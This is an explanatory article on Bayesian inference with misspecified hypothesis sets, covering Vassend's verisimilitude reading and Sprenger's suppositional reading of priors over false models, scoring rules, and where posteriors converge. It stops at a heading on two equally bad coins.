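# Bayesian inference when every hypothesis is false

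## What does Bayesian inference assume about its hypotheses?

In Bayesian inference, an inquirer assigns a probability to each hypothesis in a list and uses Bayes' rule to revise those probabilities as observations come in. Statisticians use this method to estimate quantities and compare models, and philosophers of science use it to work out when and how strongly evidence supports a theory. The probability of a hypothesis is usually understood as the probability that the hypothesis is true.

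Yet scientists routinely apply Bayesian inference to hypotheses they know to be false. They fit straight lines to curved relationships. Linguists draw the history of a language family as a tree whose branches never rejoin, although neighbouring languages often borrow from each other. Philosophers and statisticians disagree about what the probabilities mean in such cases, and whether the usual rule for revising them is still right.

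### Bayes' rule

The method needs two ingredients. The prior probability of a hypothesis H, written P(H), expresses how plausible the inquirer finds H before looking at the data. The likelihood, written P(E | H), is the probability that H gives to the data E actually observed. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the result:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The left-hand side is the posterior probability, which is how plausible H is given the data. The divisor P(E) is the sum of likelihood times prior over every hypothesis on the list, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1.

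Tokhadze (2022), in *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief*, describes a doctor whose patient tests positive for a skin disease. The test comes up positive for 95% of people with the disease and 5% of people without it, and one person in 10,000 has it. Likelihood times prior is 0.95 × 0.0001 = 0.000095 for the hypothesis of disease and 0.05 × 0.9999 = 0.049995 for the hypothesis of no disease. Dividing the first product by the sum of both gives a posterior probability of disease of about 0.0019. The positive result makes the disease almost nineteen times as probable as before, but still very improbable.

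In the doctor's case, one of the two hypotheses must be true, but the arithmetic does not depend on that. Dividing by P(E) makes the posteriors sum to 1 whichever hypotheses are on the list, so even if all of them are false, one may end up with nearly all the probability.

### The Law of Likelihood

The positive result was nineteen times more probable if the patient had the disease than if she did not. According to the Law of Likelihood, a principle that goes back to the philosopher Ian Hacking, data favour one hypothesis over another exactly when the first makes the data more probable than the second does. The ratio of the two likelihoods, here 19, measures how strongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* explains that Bayesians do not need to assume this law separately, since under Bayes' rule the data affect the comparison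 of two hypotheses only through that ratio. The absolute size of a likelihood is irrelevant. Any particular run of a hundred coin tosses is very improbable on every reasonable hypothesis about the coin, and this is not evidence against any of them. Hacking later doubted that a ratio of a given size represents the same amount of evidence in every application, a problem that *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) tries to address by calibrating the ratio.

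Likelihoodists accept the law of likelihood but regard most priors as too subjective for science. They want statisticians to publish likelihoods and let readers calculate posteriors if they want them. Because likelihoodists have given up Bayes' rule as a general logic of evidence, they must take the law as an axiom. They also restrict it to hypotheses that fix exact probabilities for the data, such as "the chance of heads is 0.65". This excludes "the chance of heads is above 0.65", because its likelihood depends on how much weight one gives to each chance above 0.65, and those weights are a prior.

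The statistician Richard Royall separated three questions about data: what they support, what to believe given them, and what to do. Likelihoods alone are enough to answer only the first. The doctor's result strongly favours disease over health, but whether to believe the patient has the disease also depends on how rare it is, and whether to treat it depends also on how much harm the medicine does to a healthy person. Bayesians want to answer all three questions, so they need priors. But they agree with those who use likelihoods alone about how the data bear on the hypotheses, so a fault in the likelihood would affect both approaches.

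### Where the truth may lie

The hypothesis set is all the hypotheses to which an inquirer assigns probabilities. (Statisticians call it the model, or the model class.) Often a number indexes its members, as when the set contains every possible chance of heads between 0 and 1. In *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) calls a set of distributions p(·; θ) correctly specified if some value of θ gives the distribution that produced the data, and misspecified if no value does. Jewson thinks correct specification almost never happens in practice. Collecting more data generally does not fix a misspecified set, though it does reduce the influence of a badly chosen prior.

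The standard theory assumes correct specification, meaning that one of the hypotheses is true. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, write that Bayesian inference proceeds from "knowledge of a complete and true model". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004) holds that any good logic of evidence should, as evidence accumulates, show false hypotheses to be probably false and true ones to be probably true. Bayesian logic can meet this standard only if a true hypothesis is among those considered.

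José Bernardo and Adrian Smith, in their textbook *Bayesian Theory* (1994), distinguished three situations, with the letter M standing for the hypothesis set. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, define them as follows:

- M-closed: the true process is in the set, though the inquirer does not know which member it is.
- M-complete: the true process is outside the set. The inquirer could write it down, or at least write down a full account of what she believes it to be, but works with simpler hypotheses because they are easier to compute with or to explain.
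- M-open: the true process is outside the set and the inquirer cannot write it down, for lack of time, expertise or computing power, or because it is simply too difficult.

Usage varies at the border between the last two. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) reserves "M-open" for processes that nobody can conceptualise, and counts a process as M-complete if it is conceivable but too complex to include. Meteorologists understand the physics of a tropical storm in outline but could never turn it into an exact probability distribution, so the storm is M-complete on this definition and M-open on the one that Yao and colleagues use. Their definition is more useful here because it matters to the inquirer whether she has the true distribution to compare her hypotheses with.

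*Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) calls both the M-closed and M-complete settings simplifications of reality. It argues that there is little reason to believe even a very flexible model reflects the truth, except in rare situations such as computer simulations, where someone wrote the true process. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes M-open as the more realistic setting for economics, but notes that most of the theoretical results are for the M-closed setting.

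### Grading a false hypothesis

If every hypothesis is false, an inquirer can still ask which is least bad, but she needs a scale. Scoring rules provide one. A scoring rule takes a probabilistic forecast p and the outcome y that then occurred, and returns a grade. Two common rules, with higher grades better, are

logarithmic score: log p(y)

quadratic score: 2p(y) − (sum of the squares of all the forecast's probabilities)

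Both are proper, which means that no forecast has a higher expected score than the true probabilities do.

An inquirer considers only two hypotheses about a bent coin, that its chance of heads is 1% and that it is 25%. Both are wrong, because the coin lands heads 10% of the time. When it lands heads, the 1% hypothesis gets a logarithmic score of −4.61 (using natural logarithms) and the 25% hypothesis gets −1.39. When it lands tails, they get −0.01 and −0.29. Each hypothesis's expected score is the average of its two scores, weighted 0.1 for heads and 0.9 for tails. Its loss is the expected score of the true probabilities minus its own expected score.

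| Forecast of heads | Expected log score | Loss | Expected quadratic score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.470 | 0.144 | 0.804 | 0.016 |
| 10% (true) | −0.325 | 0 | 0.820 | 0 |
| 25% | −0.398 | 0.072 | 0.775 | 0.045 |

The loss in logarithmic score has a name of its own, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a true distribution q and a hypothesis p it is

KL(q, p) = sum over outcomes y of q(y) × log [q(y) / p(y)]

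For the 25% hypothesis, the divergence is 0.1 × log(0.1/0.25) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.75), or 0.072, as in the table. The divergence is zero only when p and q are the same distribution, and swapping p and q usually changes its value.

Both rules rank the truth first, but they rank the two false hypotheses differently. The logarithmic score favours 25% because it penalises the 1% hypothesis heavily for treating heads as nearly impossible. The quadratic score favours 1% because it is nearer to 10% than 25% is. No further fact about the coin can determine which ranking to use, because that depends on what the forecasts are for. A person who would be ruined by an unforeseen head has reason to prefer the logarithmic score.

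An inquirer who uses Bayes' rule has already chosen to judge hypotheses by the logarithmic score, perhaps without noticing. The likelihood of a hypothesis on a series of independent tosses is the product of the probabilities it gave to each result, so the logarithm of the likelihood is the sum of the logarithmic scores. One argument for this choice is that, when more than two outcomes are possible, the logarithmic score is, under regularity conditions, essentially the only proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to what actually happened, and not on how the forecast spread the rest. It is a further question whether an inquirer should want that property. Yao and colleagues prefer the logarithmic score partly for this reason, but they also say that the choice of rule can depend on the application.

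### A straight line through a curve

The philosopher Olav Vassend uses an example from meteorology in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (2018). Researchers want to know how a tropical storm's highest wind speed, y, depends on its lowest air pressure, x. One formula in use makes y proportional to a power of (1010 − x), plus an error term. The formula rests on physically impossible idealisations, so the researchers know before measuring any storms that no parameter values make it true.

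Vassend (2018), in *A Verisimilitude Framework for Inductive Inference, With an Application to Phylogenetics*, then restricts the hypothesis set to straight lines, L(x) = αx + β, and supposes the inquirer knows that the true relation t(x) is not a straight line. To give the lines likelihoods, Vassend assumes that measured wind speeds are normally distributed around the line, with the same spread at every pressure. Each line then gives a definite probability to any set of measurements, so the inquirer can put a prior over slopes and intercepts and apply Bayes' rule as usual. The set is misspecified, and the case is M-open because nobody can write down t(x).

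Suppose the inquirer wants to put up a building that will survive these storms. A single bad underestimate could bring the building down, so she cares about the largest gap between t(x) and L(x) over the range of pressures she expects, much more than about the line's average error. An insurer who pays out on many storms a year might reasonably care about the average squared error instead, even when using the same measurements and the same set of lines.

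### Two complaints

The builder's position invites two different complaints about Bayesian inference.

One problem concerns the prior. Suppose a statistician knows that every line in her hypothesis set is false. Her background knowledge then rules out the whole set, so the axioms of probability require her to give every line probability 0. No data can change this, because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior. If she instead spreads positive probability over the lines, as working statisticians do, it is hard to say what the numbers are probabilities of. Vassend calls this the interpretive problem. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* reports the same tension as the main objection to averaging over models when the truth is not among them. Most proposed remedies reinterpret the probability, for example as the probability that a line is the closest to the truth in the set.

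The other complaint is that the line with the highest likelihood is generally not the one the builder wants, as Vassend shows. With normally distributed errors, a line's likelihood depends on the sum of its squared errors over all the measurements, whereas the builder wants the line with the smallest maximum error.

The puzzle about priors and the complaint about the likelihood are separate problems, though they are easy to confuse because so many examples display both. The insurer has only the first. Every line in the set is as false for him as for the builder, but the likelihood favors lines with small squared errors, which is what he wants. A meteorologist who sincerely but wrongly believes the relation is linear has only the second. Her positive probabilities have their textbook meaning, but if she is advising the builder, the likelihood will still lead her to the wrong line. Likelihoodists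 also avoid the puzzle about priors, because they have none, but the complaint about the likelihood applies fully to them.

Even when the truth is in the set, the model with the highest likelihood may not predict best. Suppose the relation is a very slightly bent parabola, and the inquirer is using ten measurements to choose between "some straight line" and "some parabola". Every straight line is a limiting case of a parabola, so the best-fitting parabola always has a likelihood at least as high as the best-fitting line. But it may also fit the noise in those ten points, and then the line will predict the eleventh better. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) makes the general point that a simplification of a complex true model may out-predict the true model until data are plentiful. The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober therefore recommend scoring a model by the logarithm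 of its best likelihood minus its number of adjustable parameters, a measure that statisticians know as AIC. The example applies less directly to Bayesians than to people who compare best fits, because a Bayesian averages the likelihood over a model's parameter values, weighted by the prior. Still, the resulting posterior measures how probable it is that the relation is a parabola, whereas the inquirer wanted to know which model, fitted to ten points, would predict best.

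Vassend combines the two complaints in *Justifying the Norms of Inductive Inference* (2019). If none of the hypotheses is true, Vassend argues, we can only look for the one that is best in some sense, and depending on what "best" means, the likelihood may be the wrong way to measure how the evidence bears on which one that is. Vassend therefore treats the prior as a judgment of how plausible it is that a hypothesis is the best in the set. He also replaces the likelihood with an evidential measure, which can be any rule for scoring how well a hypothesis did on the data. The builder could then score each line by its largest error on the recorded storms.

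## What can a positive probability for a known falsehood mean?

A statistician who spreads probability over straight lines that she knows to be false breaks the axioms of probability, at least as Bayesians usually read them. In *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*, Vassend writes out the usual reading in full. Let K be everything the inquirer knows beforehand, and let A be any group of hypotheses joined by "or". Then:

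- Axiom 1: p(A) = 1 if K entails that at least one hypothesis in A is true.
- Axiom 2: no hypothesis has a negative probability.
- Axiom 3: p(A) is the sum of the probabilities of the hypotheses in A if K entails that at most one of them is true.

If K rules out a line H, then K entails not-H, so p(not-H) = 1 by axiom 1. K also entails that exactly one of H and not-H is true, so p(H or not-H) = 1 by axiom 1, and this equals p(H) + p(not-H) by axiom 3. Therefore p(H) = 0, and the same is true of every other line.

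In practice there are infinitely many lines, and statisticians spread probability over them as a density. Any single line then has probability 0 even if one of them is true, so the problem concerns ranges of lines. If K entails that no line with a slope between 1 and 2 is true, that range should get probability 0, but a statistician may well report 0.7.

Adding a further hypothesis, "none of the above", would ensure that the set contains a truth. But Sprenger (2019), in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference*, points out that this hypothesis would take all or nearly all of the probability. The lines would have probabilities at or near 0 both before and after the data, so the inquirer could not tell a good line from a bad one. A referee suggested to Vassend that the probabilities could instead be based on only part of K, leaving out whatever rules out the lines. Vassend accepts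 that this blocks the derivation, but asks what knowledge the inquirer may leave out.

### How common the problem is

Many false models do not raise this problem. Vassend (2016), in *Bayesian Statistical Inference and Approximate Truth*, separates the hypotheses an inquirer cares about from the auxiliary assumptions that connect them to data. Someone weighing an object may assume that the scale's errors follow a bell curve. They never do exactly, so the statistical model as a whole is false. But the object does have a mass, so "It weighs 2 kg" is either true or false, and the inquirer can give it an ordinary probability of being true. If the assumption about errors is badly wrong, that probability will be inaccurate, but its meaning is still clear.

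By contrast, if wind speed does not change at a constant rate as pressure changes, the slope of a line through the storm data does not correspond to any constant rate in the world. "The slope is 2" then has a meaning only inside the model. The same is true of the multiplier and exponent in the more realistic formula for storms. Vassend thinks this is typical of regression, because researchers choose lines, parabolas or exponentials for their simplicity, and few relationships in nature belong to such a family.

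Biologists and linguists who study evolutionary trees want to know the tree itself. They use Bayesian methods to find the tree with the highest posterior probability, although every candidate leaves out relationships they know about and treats each lineage split as instantaneous. Sprenger adds the example of null hypotheses, which scientists test every day. These usually state that a treatment has no effect or that two variables are causally independent, but there is nearly always some minuscule effect.

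Bayesians advertise the prior as a principled way to use background knowledge, but this is hard to do in practice when nobody can say what the prior is a probability of. Vassend suspects that this is one reason why default priors, which ignore background knowledge altogether, are popular.

### Three quick repairs

Most philosophers first think of keeping the probability axioms and changing the propositions. An inquirer may be certain that "the chance of heads is 25%" is false, but "25% is the best hypothesis in the set" could still be true, so the inquirer can give it a positive probability.

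Vassend objects that Bayes' rule needs a likelihood as well as a prior, and the new proposition does not supply one. Suppose the set contains only 1% and 25%, and "best" means nearest to the true chance. If 25% is best, the true chance might be 14% or 90%, so we cannot say how probable heads is. The tosses are also no longer independent. If we know only that 25% is the best hypothesis, a run of heads suggests that the true chance is higher and makes another head more probable, whereas it would be irrelevant to the next toss if we knew the chance was exactly 25%.

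An inquirer could recover a likelihood by averaging over all the true chances for which 25% would be best. This requires a prior over the true chances, which she can specify for a coin but not in the M-open case, where she cannot write down the true process. Vassend's objection is therefore strongest in the M-open case, which is also where the interpretive problem is most pressing.

The statistician Stephen Walker gave a more exact version of the proposal in *Bayesian Inference with Misspecified Models* (2013). Walker takes the prior to be about θ*, the member of the set that diverges least from the true distribution. Vassend objects that the likelihood is still about θ, the hypothesis that the data actually follow a given distribution. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior and a likelihood for the same hypothesis, but "θ is true" and "θ is the least divergent" are different hypotheses. Vassend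 acknowledges that Walker recognizes this difficulty.

The psychologists Richard Morey and Jeffrey Rouder, with the philosopher Jan-Willem Romeijn, proposed in *The Humble Bayesian* (2013) that researchers give odds instead of probabilities. In their view, models are neither true nor false, and stating odds of 5 to 1 between two models does not imply that either is true. Odds between two models do leave open how much probability the pair has in total. But Vassend asks what such odds mean if neither model could be true. They cannot be a ratio of the models' probabilities of being true, because that would be 0 divided by 0. Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi avoid the question by not reading posteriors as beliefs at all, which Vassend regards as giving up.

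### Idealised theories as conditionals

The philosopher Michael Shaffer had raised a related problem in *Bayesian Confirmation of Theories That Incorporate Idealizations* (2001). Shaffer holds that a theory resting on an idealisation is really a conditional, such as "if there were no friction, bodies would move in such and such a way". A conditional can be true even if its if-clause is false, so the theory need not have probability 0. But a Bayesian can't calculate a posterior probability for the conditional without a prior, and Shaffer argues that no available account provides a way to assign that prior. Bayesians would then have to concede that no idealised theory has ever received any confirmation. Shaffer finds that incredible and concludes that Bayesianism as it stands is wrong.

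Vassend and Sprenger both try to keep Bayesianism by changing what the probability of a hypothesis means. Sprenger's proposal is close to Shaffer's, but replaces the probability of a conditional with a conditional probability.

### The probability of being closest to the truth

Vassend shows that interpreting a hypothesis's probability as the probability that it is approximately true conflicts with axiom 3. Suppose a hypothesis is approximately true if it is within five percentage points of the true chance. Bayesian inference needs hypotheses that exclude one another, but 24% and 25% can both be approximately true, and an inquirer may be almost certain of each. The two probabilities would then add up to nearly 2.

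Usually only one hypothesis can be the closest to the truth, so Vassend reads p(H) as the probability that H is closest to the truth among the hypotheses in the set. Closeness to the truth, or verisimilitude, has been a topic in philosophy since Karl Popper's work in the 1960s. Vassend assumes a measure v that gives each hypothesis a number, higher for hypotheses more similar to the truth, and requires only that the true hypothesis get the highest value if it is in the set. The new axioms are the old ones with "is true" replaced:

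- p(A) = 1 if K entails that at least one hypothesis in A maximises v.
- No hypothesis has a negative probability.
- p(A) is the sum of the probabilities of its members if K entails that at most one of them maximises v.

The probabilities no longer have to be 0 when we know that every line is false, because some line may still be the closest. There is always a closest line if, for example, v is continuous and the set is closed and bounded. When the truth is in the set and is the only hypothesis that maximises v, the new probabilities equal the old ones.

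The probability of a hypothesis now depends on its rivals. If the set contains only H and one other line, p(H) is the probability that H is closer to the truth than that line. If the inquirer replaces that line with another, p(H) may change even though she has learned nothing about storms.

This looks very much like the repair Vassend rejected, which assigned a probability to "H is the best hypothesis". Vassend insists that it differs because the probability still belongs to H itself, which has a likelihood. On this view, H remains a simple hypothesis, and the complexity lies in the attitude that the probability expresses. This lets the inquirer write down Bayes' rule, but it is doubtful that it gives her the right answer.

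Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 10% or 20%, with equal probability, but the hypothesis set contains only 1% and 25%. The hypothesis numerically closest to the true chance is 1% if the chance is 10%, and 25% if it is 20%, so each has probability 0.5 of being closest. The coin then lands heads. Heads is twice as probable if the chance is 20% as if it is 10%, so the probability that 25% is closest should rise to 0.67. But Bayes' rule applied to the two hypotheses uses their own likelihoods, 0.01 and 0.25, and gives the 25% hypothesis a probability of 0.96. The verisimilitude reading therefore makes sense of the prior but not of the posterior that Bayes' rule produces. Vassend partly concedes this at the end of the paper, remarking that the new reading may sometimes justify a measure of evidence other than the likelihood, and a different rule for updating.

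### Supposing that the set contains the truth

Sprenger reads the figure of 0.96 as the probability we would give to a chance of 25% if we supposed that the chance was either 1% or 25%.

Sprenger arrived at this reading from a question about likelihoods. Everyone agrees that two rolls of a fair die produce two sixes with probability 1/36, and would agree even if no die were perfectly fair, so the number does not describe any real die. Sprenger (2017), *Conditional Degree of Belief*, and the later paper explain it using a suggestion by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. To judge how probable the sixes are given that the die is fair, we suppose that it is fair and reason from there. In every possible world where the die behaves fairly, the chance of two sixes is 1/36, and we match our degree of belief to that chance. Ramsey had people add the supposition to what they already know, but Sprenger lets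 it override what they know, since we may be quite sure that the die is loaded.

Sprenger then extends this to priors and posteriors. Three statements about idealised models cannot all be true: that a positive p(H) is a degree of belief in the truth of H, that H belongs to a statistical model M with several rival hypotheses, and that M is a strong idealisation which is probably or certainly false. Scientists do work with such models, so Sprenger gives up the first statement. A statistician's p(H) is really p(H | M), the degree of belief she would have in H if she supposed that some hypothesis in M described the storms correctly. Bayes' rule still applies under that supposition.

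If an inquirer gives her hypothesis set even a one-in-a-billion chance of containing the truth, she can compute p(H | M) as an ordinary conditional probability, dividing the probability of each hypothesis by the total for the set. The division fails only when the total is exactly 0, and then she needs Sprenger's view that we can judge a conditional probability directly, without computing it as a ratio. This gives the conditional reading an advantage over the verisimilitude reading, because many scientists are nearly certain that their models are false but few have a proof.

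Vassend objects that the proposal gives no guidance. We can easily suppose that pressure and wind speed are linearly related, but this doesn't tell us which line would then be most probable, because we can imagine strange worlds in which wind speed follows different lines. Sprenger agrees but doesn't consider this a fault. Supposing H fixes the probability of the data, but supposing M does not fix the prior, and subjective Bayesians have always allowed reasonable people to choose different priors. The inquirer might favor lines that hold in worlds similar to ours, lines that are probably close to the truth, the most evenly spread prior her constraints allow, or a prior that stakeholders will accept as impartial. Sprenger therefore presents the suppositional reading as a framework that can accommodate Vassend's proposal and others.

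### Does each reading translate into the other?

Vassend takes the missing guidance from David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals. On a simplified version of that theory, "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true if B holds in the possible world most similar to ours in which A holds. Vassend then writes a third set of axioms by replacing "H maximises v" in the verisimilitude axioms with "H is true in the world most similar to ours where some hypothesis in the set is true", with similarity given by a measure s.

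The two sets of axioms are then versions of each other. Given a ranking of worlds by similarity, we can rank each hypothesis by the most similar world in which it is true, which gives a measure of verisimilitude. Given a ranking of hypotheses instead, we can assign each world the rank of the best hypothesis that is true in it. Either way, H is the hypothesis closest to the truth exactly when H is true in the most similar world where some hypothesis in the set is true. Vassend concludes that asking how probable one of these claims is amounts to asking how probable the other is.

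In *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities* (2021), Ilkka Niiniluoto, one of the main theorists of verisimilitude, calls this intuition "basically correct" but says the technical details need elaboration and correction. He recommends the tools in his book *Truthlikeness* (1987) for combining verisimilitude with Bayesian probability.

If each world takes the rank of the best hypothesis true in it, two worlds where the same line holds must tie, even if one is just like ours in other respects and the other has no oceans. The translation therefore loses information, but it keeps the information about which line is closest. A world like ours, where no line holds, gets no rank unless v also covers hypotheses outside the set. The construction also depends on the notion of a most similar world. In *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, Hájek attacks this notion on general grounds,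 finding structural problems with both "most" and "similar".

A more serious limitation is that Vassend translates the verisimilitude reading into a version of the counterfactual reading that is not quite Sprenger's. In the coin example, if the real chance of heads is 20%, the most similar world allowed by the set is one where the chance is 25%. If the real chance is 10%, it is one where the chance is 1%. After a head, the probability that 25% holds in the most similar world is 0.67, the same as the probability that 25% is closest to the truth. Sprenger instead supposes that one of the two hypotheses is true and updates inside that supposition, which gives 0.96, so the readings can disagree after a single toss even when they agree on every prior.

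### How aims change the prior

Under the verisimilitude reading, an inquirer needs to know what counts as close before she can choose a prior. Vassend illustrates this with the lines for storms. One measure judges a line by its largest error over the relevant pressures, and another by its smallest error:

v(L) = −max |t(x) − L(x)|

w(L) = −min |t(x) − L(x)|

Here t is the true curve, and the minus signs make smaller errors count as closer. Vassend supposes that the inquirer knows the wind speed at one end of the range and that wind speed is not very sensitive to pressure. Some steep lines then cannot be the closest if closeness is measured by the largest error, but steep lines do better than gentle ones if it is measured by the smallest error.

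An example with invented numbers shows why. Let x be the fall in pressure, from 0 to 50 millibars. The inquirer knows that the wind is 20 knots when x is 0, and that each further millibar adds between 0.5 and 1.5 knots. So the true curve climbs from 20 knots to somewhere between 45 and 95. Line A climbs from 0 to 100 knots, and line B from 1 to 99. Both lines start too low, end too high and are steeper than the true curve throughout, so each has its largest error at one end. B is one knot nearer to the truth than A at both ends. B's largest error is therefore smaller than A's, whatever the true curve is, and a builder who cares about the largest error should give A probability 0.

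A starts below the true curve and ends above it, so it must cross the curve somewhere. Its smallest error is therefore 0, the best possible. A less steep line that starts at 0 might never reach the curve.

The smallest-error measure shows the contrast clearly, but it is a poor example of a probability distribution. Line B, like line A, is certain to cross the true curve, so each is maximally close with probability 1, and their probabilities sum to 2. Vassend's axioms allow this because they require probabilities to add up only where no more than one hypothesis can be closest. But Bayes' rule needs probabilities that sum to 1 over the set of hypotheses. Vassend warned in 2016 that ties cause this kind of trouble when some models contain others.

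The point about aims does not depend on that measure. Suppose the builder and the insurer both know the true curve exactly. The builder gives probability 1 to the line with the smallest maximum error, and the insurer gives probability 1 to the line with the smallest average squared error. These lines generally differ, even though the builder and the insurer agree completely about storms.

Vassend concludes from cases like these that practical aims help determine which Bayesian probabilities are rational. Philosophers call this pragmatic encroachment. Many accept that whether someone knows something may depend on what is at stake, but hardly any accept a similar influence on Bayesian probabilities. Standard decision theory keeps aims in a separate utility function. Vassend argues that this separation fails when all the hypotheses are false, because a falsehood that gets a higher probability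 than another must be better in some sense, and what counts as better depends on the purpose.

However, the builder and the insurer mean different things when they ask which line is closest, so they do not disagree about the probability of any one claim. Once the meaning is fixed, evidence alone determines how probable each answer is. An ordinary Bayesian can accept this, since people's aims have always influenced which questions they ask. Vassend would reply that both people assign probabilities to the same lines, not to claims about closeness, but the coin example has already cast doubt on how much that distinction matters. Still, a prior over false hypotheses is good for a particular purpose, so the builder should not borrow the insurer's just because they have the same data about storms.

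Sprenger's reading raises another problem for the argument. He takes a higher probability to mean that a hypothesis would be more plausible if the set contained the truth. Someone who adopts this reading and chooses the most evenly spread prior has not ranked the lines by how well they serve any practical purpose. Vassend can call that choice arbitrary, but would need a further argument to show that it is irrational.

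### Degrees of truth

In the blog post *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, Richard Ngo goes further and rejects Bayesianism as a general theory of reasoning, because it assigns degrees of belief to propositions that are simply true or false. Newtonian mechanics is false, but it is far closer to the truth than Aristotle's physics and less close than general relativity, which is not fully true either. Ngo would keep Bayesian reasoning for the special case where all the relevant hypotheses are already under consideration, one is exactly true, and the others are all equally false.

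Ngo wants to use degrees of truth for everything else, and to apply them to whole models instead of single propositions. "The Earth is a sphere" seems mostly true, but by the definition of a sphere it implies that "every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its centre", which seems ridiculous because there are mountains. A proposition's apparent degree of truth therefore depends on how it is phrased. Ngo hopes to avoid this problem by asking how well the spherical model as a whole fits the world, but admits to having no definition of a degree of truth.

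One critic commenting on the post replies that such cases vary in the size of the error. If someone says that a shop is 500 metres away, we can measure the error in metres. This objection counts against a universal scale of truth from 0 to 1, but it fits Vassend's approach well, since the builder measures closeness in knots. Ngo's own remark that treating the Earth as a sphere is fine for astronomy but terrible for choosing a ski slope also suggests that there is no single scale.

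Another commenter notes that a sphere and an ellipsoid are wrong about the Earth in different ways, and that scientists usually compare such models more to build a better one than to choose between them. Neither Vassend's reading nor Sprenger's helps with building a better model, since both only distribute probability within a given set. Another participant came to regard Bayesian learning, when the truth is not in the set, as one principled way of combining the advice of several experts. The numbers would then be weights on the experts, and nobody would have to say what they are probabilities of.

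### Acting on the probabilities

The most damaging objection in that discussion comes from a commenter who says it is unclear why anyone should maximise expected value using probabilities under the verisimilitude or counterfactual readings. Expected value is an average of how well an action would turn out under each hypothesis, weighted by the hypotheses' probabilities. The usual case for maximising it assumes that each weight is the probability that the corresponding hypothesis is true.

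Maximising expected value with verisimilitude probabilities can lead an inquirer to accept a bet she knows is bad, even when she is right about which hypothesis is closest to the truth. Suppose she knows that a coin's chance of heads is between 5% and 12%, but her hypothesis set contains only 1% and 25%. The 1% hypothesis is certain to be closer to the true chance, so its verisimilitude probability is 1. Someone offers her a bet that wins $1 on tails and loses $20 on heads. If the chance of heads were 1%, she would gain 79 cents on average, so she would accept the bet if she maximised expected value using these probabilities. But she knows that she would actually lose between 5 cents and $1.52 on average, because the chance of heads is between 5% and 12%.

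Sprenger does not claim that his probabilities can do this. On his account, a posterior gives only the odds that would be fair if the model were correct, and it commits nobody to a bet in the real world. He compares the statistician to an engineer who calculates a cannonball's path from gravity alone and then uses experience and judgment to decide how much to correct for air resistance. Sprenger leaves open how knowledge about a model applies to what the model represents, and remarks that everyone who uses models faces the same question.

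Vassend's reading allows a partial answer, because the inquirer may choose a measure of closeness that fits the decision. She could measure each hypothesis by how much money she would lose if she acted on it. Someone who believed the chance was 25% would rightly refuse the bet, so 25% is the closer hypothesis by this measure and gets probability 1.

A well-chosen measure does not resolve a second complaint from the same discussion, that the second-best hypothesis may be arbitrarily bad. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 10% or 50%, with equal probability, and the hypotheses in the set are 12%, 30% and 48%. The inquirer must choose one, and her penalty is the square of its distance from the true chance, in percentage points. The 12% and 48% hypotheses each have probability 0.5 of being closest, while the 30% hypothesis has probability 0 because it is never the closest. Yet she should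 choose 30%, because its penalty is 400 either way, whereas each of the others has a penalty of 4 if it is closest and 1,444 if it is not, for an average of 724. The probability of being closest does not reflect how much further from the truth a hypothesis is when another is closer. To take that into account, she would need something like expected verisimilitude, which is a hypothesis's average closeness to the truth.

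## Where does the posterior go as data accumulate?

Whatever a positive probability for a false hypothesis means, Bayes' rule keeps changing it as data come in. Usually nearly all the probability ends up on the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution. For two hypotheses and independent observations, the reason takes only a few lines. Bayes' rule gives

log [P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E)] = log [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] + sum over observations of log [p₁(y) / p₂(y)]

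The first term on the right comes from the priors and stays fixed, while the second is a sum that grows with the data. By the law of large numbers, the average of the terms in that sum approaches their expected value under the true distribution q, which is KL(q, p₂) − KL(q, p₁). After n observations, the log odds are therefore roughly n times this difference. The odds grow exponentially in favour of the hypothesis with the smaller divergence, and the prior matters less and less unless it was zero.

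The bent coin that lands heads 10% of the time shows how fast this happens. The two hypotheses about its bias, 1% and 25%, had divergences of 0.144 and 0.072. If the inquirer starts with even odds and sees 10 heads in 100 tosses, her odds become about 1,340 to 1 for 25%. If she sees 100 heads in 1,000 tosses, they exceed 10³¹ to 1. She is then almost certain that the coin lands heads 25% of the time, which is two and a half times the true rate.

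Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, give the general version, which goes back to work by the statistician Robert Berk in 1966. If d(θ) is the divergence of the hypothesis θ and d* is the smallest divergence in the set, then

posterior of θ ≈ prior of θ × exp{−n (d(θ) − d*)}

For sets with a fixed number of parameters, Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart proved that, under regularity conditions, the posterior comes to resemble a bell curve that narrows around the parameter value with the smallest divergence. Jewson summarises their result.

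These results require a single closest hypothesis and a prior that gives some probability to its neighbourhood. They also require the average log score of each hypothesis to converge as data accumulate, as it does when the observations are independent draws from one unchanging process.

The last condition limits the size of the hypothesis set. By the law of large numbers, any particular rival will eventually fit the data worse than the closest hypothesis. But there may be no sample size by which all the rivals do, because if there are infinitely many, a new one may fit the data better by luck at every sample size. Pierpaolo De Blasi and Stephen Walker therefore require that a finite number of balls of any given radius, however small, can cover the whole set, with distance measured between the probability distributions. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) write in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference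 for Misspecified Linear Models* that a regression with up to fifty predictors meets this requirement, but one with no upper limit does not. They add that weaker conditions are enough when the set contains the truth.

### Two equally bad coins

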